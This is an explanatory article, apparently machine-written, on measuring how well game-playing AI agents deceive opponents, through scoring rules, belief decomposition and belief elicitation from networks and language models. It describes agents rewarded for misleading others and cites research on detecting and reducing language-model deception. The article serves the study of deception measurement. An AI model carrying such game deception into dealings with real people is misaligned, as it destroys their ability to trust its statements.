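# Measuring deception in hidden-information games by the accuracy of the opponent's beliefs

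## Hidden information, beliefs and what counts as deceiving an opponent

A game has hidden information when some player does not know a fact that matters to the outcome. In poker, the hidden fact is the opponent's cards, and in Stratego it is the ranks of the enemy's pieces. In social deduction games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, it is the membership of a small informed group that works in secret against an uninformed majority. Players gain by working out the hidden fact, and often by keeping others from working it out. Researchers who train programs to play these games have therefore looked for ways to measure how well a program deceives. By one measure, an agent deceives well if its opponent ends up with less accurate beliefs about the hidden facts than it would have had against an agent that played straightforwardly.

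### Hidden state, observation and belief

The hidden state is the fact a player does not see, an observation is anything she does see, and her belief is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible values of the hidden state. Suppose one of four players, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, is a saboteur. Ann knows she is innocent, so she starts by giving each of the others a probability of 1/3. This is the base-rate guess, the belief of a player who knows only the rules and the number of players. Ann then sees Ben walk off alone, which a saboteur does in 60% of rounds and an innocent player in 20%. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each player's starting probability by the likelihood of what she saw if that player were the saboteur, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives Ben a probability of 0.6 and Cara and Dev 0.2 each. Ann's belief is now more accurate if Ben is the saboteur,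 but less accurate if Cara or Dev is, even though nobody has misled her.

Some hidden information stays fixed throughout a game, and some can change. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a grid game that contains both kinds. The program randomly assigns each soldier to the red, green or blue team, and the teams then stay fixed. Red must find and kill the general, whose position it doesn't know at the outset, and blue soldiers can drag him across the map out of red's sight. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for updating beliefs in general, with one factor for the likelihood of the latest observation and another for the chance that the state has changed since the previous one. The second factor drops out for fixed roles but matters a good deal for the general's position, because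 a correct belief about where he is can become outdated without any misleading signal.

### A definition of deception

Not every wrong belief is the work of a deceiver. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, take their definition from the philosopher Thomas Carson: to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, when the deceiver does not hold that belief to be true. They restate it as three conditions on a signaller S and a target T:

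1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition in question, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

Belief and intention are awkward words to apply to a program, and Ward and colleagues define both by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so it would have chosen differently if the effect had been certain to happen anyway.

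The main example is a war game between two players, S and T, adapted from the economics literature on signalling. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise; S knows which, but T does not. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own), S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S scores 2 by defending, but would score only 1 by retreating honestly, because T would attack.

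When S is weak, all three conditions hold. T falsely believes that S is strong, because it holds back, as it would if it knew S was strong, and would attack if it knew S was weak. S intends T to hold back, because if T were certain to do so anyway, S would retreat and collect all 3 points. The third condition holds because S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on whether it is strong. By that reasoning, a strong S does not believe itself strong either. S still does not count as deceiving T in that case, since T's belief is true, but this behavioural sense of "believe" clearly differs from the ordinary one.

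If we describe T's beliefs as probabilities, T is uninformed rather than mistaken. A T that knows S's strategy learns nothing from seeing S defend, since both types defend, so it still assigns probability 0.9 to strong and 0.1 to weak. Those probabilities are correct given T's evidence, and T chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. The behavioural definition depends only on T's action, so it treats the 0.9 as simply believing that S is strong. Ward and colleagues accept that a continuous measure might be more precise.

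Two further cases show what the conditions exclude. Both produce a belief as false as the one in the war game, but neither counts as deception. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The sender did not deceive it because it never intended that belief. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate makes a wrong call in good faith, and the player believes it. The umpire does not meet the third condition.

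### Lying, misleading by action and concealing

A player can make an opponent's beliefs less accurate without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if nobody believes it or it happens to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade and unwittingly gives the real one. "Deceive" is a success verb, meaning that the other person must end up with a false belief, but it doesn't require a statement. Someone who packs a bag in view of a thief, so that the thief will think the house is about to be empty, deceives by action. A true statement can also deceive. When Mary is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend,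 she answers truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks, though she had a date with him the night before.

In games without speech, players can deceive only through their actions. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) distinguishes two ways a moving agent can mislead an observer about its destination. With exaggeration, the agent heads for a decoy, and the method penalizes it less the more probable the observer finds the decoy relative to the true goal. With ambiguity, the agent keeps the observer unsure between goals. Staying close to the group is Ben's equivalent of heading for a decoy. On the figures above, an innocent player stays close in 80% of rounds and a saboteur in 40%, so when Ann sees Ben stay, she lowers her probability that he is the saboteur to 0.2 and raises it to 0.4 each for Cara and Dev.

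Concealing removes evidence without adding anything false. If Ben turns off the lights and Ann cannot tell who did it, she stays at 1/3 for each. Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception. Chisholm and Feehan call it "negative deception" when someone prevents another person from gaining a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that ignorance differs from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing it is Riga. In work on games, *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) similarly separates "hiding the real", with traps the opponent does not know about, from "revealing the fiction", with fake targets. By contrast, in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018), Zhang and Zhu call a receiver deceivable over a range of states when the sender gives the same message for all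 of them, so that the receiver knows only the range. They warn that only hiding the state can backfire, since an uninformed opponent may do something the deceiver did not foresee or want.

### The basic comparison

To measure deception, an experimenter has the same opponent play the same game many times against a deceptive agent and many times against a straightforward agent, which pursues the game's goal with no incentive or instruction to mislead. The experimenter records the opponent's beliefs in both conditions and scores them against the true hidden state. The accuracy gap is the opponent's accuracy against the straightforward agent minus its accuracy against the deceptive one. Aitchison and colleagues ran an early large experiment of this kind, using agents that earned a bonus for misleading others about their role and agents that did not.

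Ann's accuracy here is the average probability she gives to the true saboteur, a cruder score than researchers would normally choose. If Ben plays straightforwardly, he walks off in 60% of rounds, when Ann gives him a probability of 0.6, and stays in the other 40%, when she gives him 0.2. Her average is 0.44. If he always stays, her average is 0.20, a gap of 0.24 from the straightforward case. If he turns off the lights, it is 0.33, a gap of 0.11. A lie would widen the gap if Ann believed it and might narrow it if she saw through it. All three methods can therefore lower Ann's accuracy if they work, so the gap alone does not identify which one Ben used. But a lack of evidence cannot push a sound reasoner below her base-rate guess, so an average of 0.20 suggests that Ben misled her.

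The same gap can also leave opponents knowing very different amounts. In the war game an honest S reveals its type, and T gives the truth a probability of 1. When S always defends, the average probability T gives the truth is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, a gap of 0.18. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, describe a second game, in which T bets on one of three equally likely numbers after a report from S. S profits from a correct bet, except that in one round in ten it profits more if T bets on the next number up. If S misreports in just those rounds, and T knows this policy, T gives 0.9 to the reported number and 0.1 to the one below it. The average is again 0.82, and the gap 0.18. But T would average 0.82 in the war game from the base rates alone, so it has learned nothing from S. In the number game the base rates alone would give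 an average of 1/3, so T has still learned a great deal from the report.

This arithmetic does not take into account what S or Ben was trying to do. Ann's numbers would be the same if Ben stayed with the group because he likes company. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests for deception in the full sense. It has to determine whether T has a false belief, what S believes, and whether S would switch to an honest policy if T's decision were guaranteed. The last step requires S's payoffs and alternatives, which a record of T's beliefs does not contain. The two-arm design can show that the agent's incentive to mislead caused the gap, provided the arms differ only in that incentive, but it does not establish the agent's reasons.

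Human ratings still give some support to measuring deception by its effect on the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which a speaker, such as a house seller, could lie about a fact, tell the truth or leave it out. Its measure takes the distance of the listener's beliefs from the truth at the end, subtracts the distance at the start, and divides by the number of things the speaker said. Across 60 dialogues rated by 20 people, this measure correlated with the ratings at 0.788, against 0.609 for a count of false statements. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in either direction reached 0.738, so most of the improvement may come from measuring the listener's beliefs at all. Because the baseline is the listener's own earlier belief, a speaker who withholds everything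 scores zero, whereas a comparison with a forthcoming speaker would detect the concealment.

### Theory of mind and its orders

Ben can stay with the group to influence what Ann believes only if he has some idea of how she will interpret it. The ability to represent what others believe, want or know, and to use it, is called theory of mind. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) divides it into orders, starting at zero for reasoning about facts in the world and adding one for each step into another's reasoning. Ann's thought that Ben is the saboteur is zero-order, and Ben's thought that Ann suspects Cara is first-order. Second-order reasoning concerns what someone believes about someone's beliefs. Aitchison and colleagues give the example of a red soldier who is about to shoot at the general while a blue soldier looks on. The shot gives red away if blue knows that red can see the general, but it may not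 if blue is unaware of the general. Red therefore has to consider what blue believes about what red knows.

Papers on social deduction games often number the orders of theory of mind one higher than the convention in which reasoning about another player's beliefs is first-order. *MultiMind* (2025), on agents for Werewolf, calls inferring another player's identity first-order and reasoning about whom the others suspect second-order. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise gives "what is Player 1's keyword?" as a first-order question, though a keyword is a fact about the game, not a belief. A claim that an agent has second-order theory of mind may therefore mean only that it can guess whom another player suspects.

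Alon and colleagues show in simulation how much a sender can gain by reasoning one step further than the receiver assumes. In each of twelve rounds, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if she refuses, both get nothing for that round. She assumes that the sender does not model her, and that it either makes random offers or wants to keep at least a certain share. Against senders that fit this assumption, she soon identifies the type, and she refuses low offers to push a self-interested sender to offer more. A sender that simulates her beliefs opens with a generous offer. A self-interested sender that did not model her would hardly ever do so, so she concludes that the offers are random. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers that follow never lead her to revise that conclusion, and she accepts them because she thinks refusing would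 gain her nothing. The sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than she expects. She updates her beliefs correctly throughout, but none of her hypotheses covers the sender she is facing. Ann is in the same position. If she knew that Ben always stays with the group when he is the saboteur, then after seeing him stay she would put the probability that he is the saboteur at 0.38, slightly above the base-rate guess.

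Anyone who reports a figure for deception therefore has to state which score produced it. Alon and colleagues count a belief as false whenever some wrong type seems at least as likely as the true one, so Ann has a false belief at 1/3 each, before anybody has moved. Whoever reports the figure also has to make clear whose belief it describes, since four blue soldiers with different views of the map hold different beliefs, and Abdulhai and colleagues obtained their listener's beliefs by asking a separate language model. The comparison might be with the opponent's earlier belief, the base-rate guess or play against a straightforward agent, and the war game and the number game show how much depends on the choice. The cause matters too, because the deceiver may be responsible for a false belief, but so may an unlucky observation, a general who has moved, or the opponent's bad reasoning.

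## Scoring a belief against the truth, and what a fall in the score means

In the saboteur example, Ann's accuracy was the average probability she gave to the true saboteur. This score is easy to compute, but it can rank a badly deceived player above a well-informed one. A betting game small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens and what other scores measure.

The agent receives a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, then either bets or checks (declines to bet). It bets every strong hand and one in three weak hands. In half of all deals it therefore bets a strong hand, in a sixth it bets a weak hand, and in the remaining third it checks a weak hand. The opponent sees only the action and has to judge the hand. A check shows that the hand is weak. After a bet, a Bayesian opponent, meaning one who knows the agent's strategy and applies Bayes' rule, puts the probability of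 a strong hand at (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75.

Other opponents misjudge how often the agent bluffs. A fully trusting opponent assumes weak hands never bet, so she takes any bet as proof of a strong hand. A nearly trusting one assumes weak hands bet 1% of the time, so after a bet she gives a strong hand a probability of 0.990. An opponent who ignores the betting stays at the base rate of 0.5. The straightforward agent in this game bets strong hands and checks weak ones, so an opponent who knows its strategy always identifies the hand type correctly and with certainty.

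### Averages, the Brier score and the log score

The simplest score is the arithmetic mean of the probability the opponent gives to the truth. For the Bayesian opponent, it is 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/6 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.75. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities, is far more sensitive to confident mistakes, since a single probability of zero on the truth makes it zero.

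The log score here is the natural logarithm of the probability a player gave to the truth. It is 0 for a player who was certain and right, and negative otherwise. The average log score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so the two always rank players in the same order.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a strong hand and the outcome (1 for strong, 0 for weak). Lower scores are better. With more than two hidden states, researchers sum the squared differences over all the states, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use this summed form throughout *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For two states, the summed form is exactly twice the single-probability score, so the same forecasts may score 0.25 in one paper and 0.5 in another. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, apply the summed form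 to a language model's forecasts of wins, draws and losses in Rock-Paper-Scissors and treat the score as ranging from 0 to 1, but it can reach 2.

| Opponent | Belief in "strong" after a bet | Arithmetic mean on the truth | Geometric mean on the truth | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the agent is straightforward, and it is | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian, against the bluffing agent | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.687 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
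| Nearly trusting, against the bluffing agent | 0.990 | 0.830 | 0.461 | 0.163 | −0.774 |
| Fully trusting, against the bluffing agent | 1 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | −∞ |
| Base-rate guess | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 |

The fully trusting opponent has the highest arithmetic mean against the bluffing agent, at 0.833 compared with 0.75 for the Bayesian, even though both have seen the same bets and the Bayesian has drawn the correct conclusion from them. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the Bayesian (0.125) ahead of the trusting opponent (0.167), and so does the log score.

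The arithmetic mean fails because it is not proper. A scoring rule is proper if a player can never expect a better score by stating probabilities other than those she believes. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Suppose the Bayesian, who believes 0.75 after a bet, states a probability r. She expects to put 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r on the truth, which is 0.625 if she states her real belief and 0.75 if she claims certainty. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that, for any yes-or-no event, the best statement is always 0 or 1 when the score is the plain probability placed on the truth. This matters even if the experimenter reads beliefs out of a program and nobody is gaming the score. An opponent who is overconfident for any reason will look better informed than she is, and a successful bluffer will look harmless.

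The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. If the Bayesian states r, her expected Brier score after a bet is 0.75(1 − r)² + 0.25r², which is lowest at r = 0.75. Many experiments report a coarser measure, the share of games in which the player's top suspect is the right one. Gneiting and Raftery class this measure as proper but not strictly proper. In the betting game, it gives the Bayesian, the nearly trusting and the fully trusting opponents the same score, because all three guess "strong" after a bet and "weak" after a check, and are right in five deals out of six.

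The log score gives the fully trusting opponent minus infinity, however many hands she judged correctly, because she thought the bluffs were impossible. Wang and Liu avoid this by adding a small constant to every probability before taking the logarithm. The constant then largely determines the result. A constant of 0.001 would give the trusting opponent about −1.15, and one millionth would give her about −2.30. A paper that reports average log scores for overconfident players therefore has to report the constant too. It also has to specify whether higher scores are better, since Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties.

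### Calibration

A player is calibrated if events she gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time. The Bayesian is calibrated. After each bet, she gives a probability of 0.75 that the hand is strong, and three bets in four come from strong hands. The nearly trusting opponent gives a probability of 0.990 in the same situation, so she is overconfident.

Calibration alone does not make a belief accurate. The base-rate guess is also calibrated, since half of all hands are strong, but an opponent who makes it has learned nothing. Gneiting and Raftery therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the degree to which a player concentrates her probabilities on few outcomes. Sharpness alone is also inadequate, since the fully trusting opponent is as sharp as possible even when she is deceived.

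Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits in expectation into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, when lower scores are better. Uncertainty is the expected score from always guessing the base rate. Resolution measures how far the true frequencies, given each of a player's different statements, spread around the base rate. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated player.

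For the Brier score, the uncertainty is 0.25. The frequency of strong hands is 0.75 after a bet and 0 after a check, so the resolution is 2/3 × (0.75 − 0.5)² + 1/3 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.125. The Bayesian's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The trusting opponent distinguishes bets from checks just as well, so she has the same resolution, but her overconfidence adds 2/3 × (1 − 0.75)² = 0.042, for a score of 0.167.

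### Splitting the log score into information and error

For the log score, a similar split separates what the agent allowed the opponent to learn from what she got wrong. Let Y be the hidden state and O everything the opponent observes. Let p(y|o) be the correct posterior, meaning the probability of state y after observation o, computed from the strategy the agent really uses. Let q(y|o) be the probability the opponent gives it. After observation o the hidden state is y with probability p(y|o), so her expected log score is

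Σ p(y|o) ln q(y|o) = Σ p(y|o) ln p(y|o) − Σ p(y|o) ln [p(y|o) / q(y|o)],

where both sums run over the possible states. The first sum on the right is minus the entropy of the correct posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 for a certain outcome and ln 2 = 0.693 for an even chance. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct posterior and the opponent's belief, which is 0 if they coincide and positive if they differ. As *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) points out, this property is what makes the log score strictly proper.

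Averaging over all observations turns the first sum into −H(Y|O), minus the uncertainty that remains on average once the opponent has seen everything she is going to see. Mutual information, I(Y;O), is the amount by which the observations reduce uncertainty, so H(Y|O) = H(Y) − I(Y;O). Substituting this gives

expected log score = −H(Y) + I(Y;O) − expected KL divergence.

The first term, the score of the base-rate guess, depends only on the rules of the game. The second depends on the agent's strategy and on what the opponent can see. The third depends on how well the opponent understands that strategy and reasons from it.

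The straightforward agent's betting carries the full 0.693 of information, so an opponent who knows its strategy scores −0.693 + 0.693 = 0. Bluffing with a third of weak hands reduces the information to 0.318, so the Bayesian opponent scores −0.693 + 0.318 = −0.375. The nearly trusting opponent has the same 0.318 of information but loses 0.399 by misreading it, so she scores −0.693 + 0.318 − 0.399 = −0.774.

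An agent can lower the middle term by hiding its actions, or by acting the same way whatever the hidden state is. If it bet every hand, the bets would carry no information and the Bayesian's score would fall to −0.693. Bluffs that the opponent expects also lower this term, because they make a bet weaker evidence of a strong hand. The divergence grows when the agent does something the opponent has not allowed for. Bluffing can therefore lower the score through either term, depending on what the opponent knows.

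If an opponent knows the agent's strategy and reasons correctly from it, her expected score is therefore never below that of the base-rate guess, which relies on the rules alone. Her divergence is zero, and the mutual information cannot be negative because it is an average KL divergence between her beliefs after her observations and her beliefs before them. She can still score lower than she would against the straightforward agent.

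The opponent's highest possible expected score is −H(Y) + I(Y;O). *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) similarly concludes that a weather forecaster who already makes the best use of her inputs needs more information to improve. A low score therefore does not by itself show that the opponent reasoned badly. Wang and Liu note that even a perfect forecast of a random outcome has a log loss equal to the outcome's entropy.

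Bröcker's version of the split compares a player's statements with the true frequencies that go with those statements, whereas the identity above compares them with the correct posterior given everything she saw. An opponent who ignores the betting and always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so in Bröcker's terms she has no resolution and no reliability penalty. In the identity, she has 0.318 of information available and loses all of it to divergence. Bröcker's terms require only a record of beliefs and outcomes. The identity also requires the agent's strategy, but it lets an experimenter distinguish an agent who gave nothing away from an opponent who ignored what she saw.

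### Why evidence cannot lower the expected probability of the truth

The arithmetic mean is a poor way to rank opponents, but it obeys a similar guarantee. Suppose an opponent's beliefs are correct given what she has seen. After observation o, the truth is y with probability p(y|o), and she gives y that same probability, so she expects to put Σ p(y|o)² on the truth. Before the observation, she expected to put Σ p(y)² on it. Each p(y) is the average of p(y|o) over the possible observations. The average of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so the expected probability on the truth cannot fall. It rises by the variance of the later probabilities, summed over the states. In the betting game that variance is 0.125 for each of the two hands, so the Bayesian's expected probability on the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

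The guarantee holds only on average. In the one-sixth of deals where a weak hand bets, the probability the Bayesian assigns to the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The bluff misleads her in those deals, but her average score over all deals still rises.

The guarantee does hold for each hidden state taken separately, which is useful because experimenters often analyse only the games in which the agent had something to hide. If the true state is y, each observation o is p(y|o)/p(y) times as likely as it is overall. The expected probability on y is then the average of p(y|o)² over all games, divided by p(y), which is at least p(y). This is why Ann's 0.38 for Ben, once she knew his strategy, was above her starting point of 1/3. A similar argument works for the log score.

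Unlike the log score, the Brier score can worsen on average in games with a particular true state, even when the opponent reasons perfectly. Suppose the opponent gives a state a probability of 0.9, and evidence moves this to 0.8 or to 1 with equal chance. In the games where that state is the true one, the average Brier score worsens from 0.010 to 0.018, although the average over all games improves. A researcher who scores only the games with a particular hidden state should therefore compare log scores with the base rate, or include the other games.

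### Bluffing in equilibrium

Game theorists call a game like this a signalling game, in which one player has private information and acts, and a second player responds. The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the second player's beliefs must follow from the first player's strategy by Bayes' rule. Beliefs in equilibrium are therefore correct given the evidence, and the divergence term is zero.

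Bluffing with a third of weak hands is an equilibrium for suitable stakes. Suppose the pot holds 2 units, the bet is 1, and the opponent's hand beats a weak hand but loses to a strong one. If she calls a bet, she loses 1 with probability 0.75 and wins 3 with probability 0.25, for an average of 0, the same as folding. She can therefore mix the two, and she calls two bets in three. A bluff then wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise, which also averages 0, the same as checking a weak hand. Neither player gains by changing strategy.

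*Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) presents a similar game for teaching bluffing and Bayes' rule in class. The economics teaching site Veconlab describes a variant in which one player draws a high or low card, then raises or folds. In equilibrium, he sometimes raises with the low card.

The agent gains from bluffing even though the opponent's probabilities are correct. An agent that never bluffs averages 1 per deal, because it wins the pot of 2 with every strong hand, when the opponent knows to fold, and nothing with weak hands. The bluffing agent averages 1.33. All of the increase comes from strong hands, which the opponent now sometimes calls, while the bluffs break even. The opponent's log score falls from 0 to −0.375 entirely through the information term, so whether the strategy as a whole counts as deception depends on whether concealing information does.

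Signalling games also have equilibria at the two extremes. In a separating equilibrium, each type of sender acts differently, and the receiver learns the truth. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, as S did in the war game, and the receiver's belief stays at the base rate. Zhang and Zhu find equilibria that separate in one range of states and pool in another. They let the receiver investigate within the pooling range and obtain noisy evidence. In terms of the identity, an investigation gives her more information without the sender's cooperation.

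Time can have the same effect. Suppose the agent keeps its hand for a second round and again bets a weak one with probability 1/3. The Bayesian's log score rises from −0.375 to −0.181, because an agent with a weak hand now has two chances to reveal it by checking. Even the nearly trusting opponent's score rises from −0.774 to −0.512, which is above the base-rate score. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, found a comparable effect in simulated pursuits where an evader conceals which of several targets he is heading for. Bayesian learning from his movements largely removed the effect of manipulating the pursuer's initial belief. An experimenter who scores beliefs only at the end of a long game may therefore miss a deception that worked earlier, when the opponent's beliefs mattered.

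Opponents with different belief scores can also have the same payoff. Against an agent that bluffs a third of the time, the fully trusting opponent folds to every bet and loses 1.33 per deal on average, just as the Bayesian does, although her log score is minus infinity. Her mistake loses her more only if the agent exploits it. If the agent bet every hand, it would win 2 per deal from her but only 1 from an opponent who knew it was doing so, because a player who notices constant bluffing starts to call, as the mathematics magazine Plus explains for a similar game.

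### Reading a fall in the score

If the opponent scores the same against both agents, the simplest explanation is that the deceptive agent had no effect on her beliefs. She may also have ignored the betting, in which case she would score −0.693, the base rate, against every agent. Checking first that her score against the straightforward agent is well above the base rate rules this out. The information and error terms can also cancel, for instance if the deceptive agent accidentally reveals as much as it deliberately distorts.

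The size of a gap depends on whether the opponent adjusts to each agent. The Bayesian's gap of 0.375 assumes that she knows which agent she is facing. If she expects a third of weak hands to bluff and then meets the straightforward agent, she gives a strong hand a probability of 0.75 after each bet and scores −0.144, so her gap is only 0.231. The nearly trusting opponent's gap is 0.769. Much of a gap may therefore come from the opponent's prior trust rather than the deceiver's skill.

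A score that falls but stays above the base rate is the hardest result to interpret, because either term may be responsible. An opponent who wrongly thinks that an agent bets 10% of its weak hands, when it really bets a third of them, scores −0.447. A Bayesian with a correct model of an agent that bets 45% of its weak hands scores almost the same, −0.449. The two can be told apart by calibration, because after a bet the first opponent gives a strong hand a probability of 0.91 but is right 75% of the time, while the Bayesian gives it 0.69 and is right 69% of the time. An opponent can also be badly wrong and still score above the base rate. Against the agent that bets a third of its weak hands, the opponent's estimate of that rate would have to drop below about 1.7%, a twentieth of the true value, before the log score fell below −0.693.

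Concealment alone cannot explain a fall below the base rate. The opponent must also have misunderstood the agent or reasoned badly, since otherwise her expected score could not be that low. This conclusion requires enough games and a base rate that includes whatever she knew privately at the start (Ann's is 1/3, not 1/4). In a single deal the Bayesian scores below the base rate whenever she meets a bluff, which is one time in six. Over 20 deals the standard error of her average is about 0.11, a third of her distance from the base rate. The nearly trusting opponent's score varies much more, because nearly all of it comes from large penalties on rare bluffs. An experimenter would need about 1,800 deals to place her average two standard errors below −0.693.

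An opponent can be wrong about this agent and still be right about agents in general. Suppose 97 agents in 100 never bluff, and the other three bluff with a third of their weak hands. Across all 100, weak hands bet 1% of the time, so the nearly trusting opponent has exactly the right belief about an agent drawn at random, and her score averages −0.028. It drops to −0.774 only in an experiment where she faces only the bluffers, and there the agent is taking advantage of trust that was reasonable.

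The choice of score affects whether an opponent's score falls as far as the base rate's. The nearly trusting opponent does worse than the base rate on the log score (−0.774 against −0.693) but clearly better on the Brier score (0.163 against 0.250), where lower is better. On the Brier score, even the fully trusting opponent does worse than the base rate only when the agent bluffs with more than half of its weak hands. Bröcker warns that we cannot predict in general how a score will rank miscalibrated players, because the penalty for miscalibration may or may not outweigh what they have learned, and that penalty differs between scores.

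The two results are still consistent. A player with correct beliefs does at least as well as the base rate on every proper score, so falling below it on any one of them shows that something in her beliefs is wrong, even if she stays above it on another.

Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of situations, so comparing different games requires one more adjustment. T's log score is −0.33 in both the war game and the number game, but the base-rate guess scores −0.33 in the first and −1.10 in the second. Meteorologists adjust for this with a skill score, which is the improvement over the base rate divided by the largest improvement possible. T's skill is 0 in the war game and 0.70 in the number game. In the betting game, the Bayesian's skill is 0.46 and the nearly trusting opponent's is −0.12. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are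 generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, but this problem disappears if the experimenter fixes the reference score in advance. In a game with known rules, she can usually calculate it before anyone plays.

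## Finding out what the opponent believes during play

All the scores above are calculated from the opponent's probabilities, which an experimenter has to obtain during the game. Belief elicitation is any procedure for doing so. The evidence may be the internal state of a neural network, an answer to a question, a vote, a bet or the position of a slider. Two methods can give quite different probabilities for the same player at the same moment, and therefore different accuracy gaps.

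### Prediction heads

If the opponent is a neural network, the experimenter can attach a prediction head, a small extra output that turns the network's internal summary of what the player has seen into a probability for each hidden state. The game program stores the true roles, so the experimenter can train the head to maximize its log score on them. Because the log score is strictly proper, a head with enough capacity and enough training games approaches the correct posterior for the agents in those games. The trained head gives these probabilities at every step without interrupting play.

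Those probabilities depend heavily on which agents the head trained against. In the betting game, a head that trains against the mix of 97 honest agents and three bluffers will learn the beliefs of the nearly trusting opponent, while one that trains against the bluffers alone will match the Bayesian. In an experiment with a bluffer, the first scores −0.774 and the second −0.375. A fall in a head's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which agents the head trained against and whether it kept learning during the experiment.

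The output also may not be the player's belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, raise this objection to linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. Training a probe requires correct labels, which add information from outside the model. The same is true of a prediction head. Ann's network may encode that Ben walked off alone, and the head may learn from the labels that saboteurs do this more often, even if the part of the network that chooses her moves never uses that information. The head would then make her look better informed than her play suggests.

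### Asking a language model

An experimenter can ask a language model for a probability directly. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, instruct the model to end its analysis with a number between 0 and 1, then have it restate the number alone so that a program can read it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten verbal classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The log score is most sensitive to probabilities near 0, so the classes are coarsest there. A player who is "almost certain" and wrong may have given the truth a probability of 0.1 or 0.001, for a score of −2.3 or −6.9.

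A list that covers only the top candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose an innocent player in a seven-player game with one saboteur names two suspects, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, leaving 0.3 for the four players she did not mention. If the saboteur is one of those four, her log score is −2.59 if she would have spread the 0.3 evenly, and minus infinity if she would have put it all on somebody else. The experimenter then has to guess her score in exactly the games where the deceiver did best. A prompt should therefore ask for a probability for every living player.

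*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the probabilities capable models state measure belief well, in terms of the information they carry. They do not always obey the rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for combinations of bets that would guarantee a profit from a model's inconsistent forecasts. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 14 questions for each of 100 stock-days, the profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% in only six of the 100 cases. Inconsistencies of that size would hardly affect an accuracy gap. The finding in the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is a more serious concern. If it holds in social deduction games, a player who has publicly accused Ben may state a high probability for him because of the accusation, whatever the evidence.

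Token probabilities avoid the need for the model to state a number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The experimenter asks whether Ben is the saboteur, requires the single character T or F as the answer, and reads the probabilities of those two tokens before the model produces either. Pal and colleagues convert them into a confidence c with the formula

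c = P(T) / [P(T) + P(F)].

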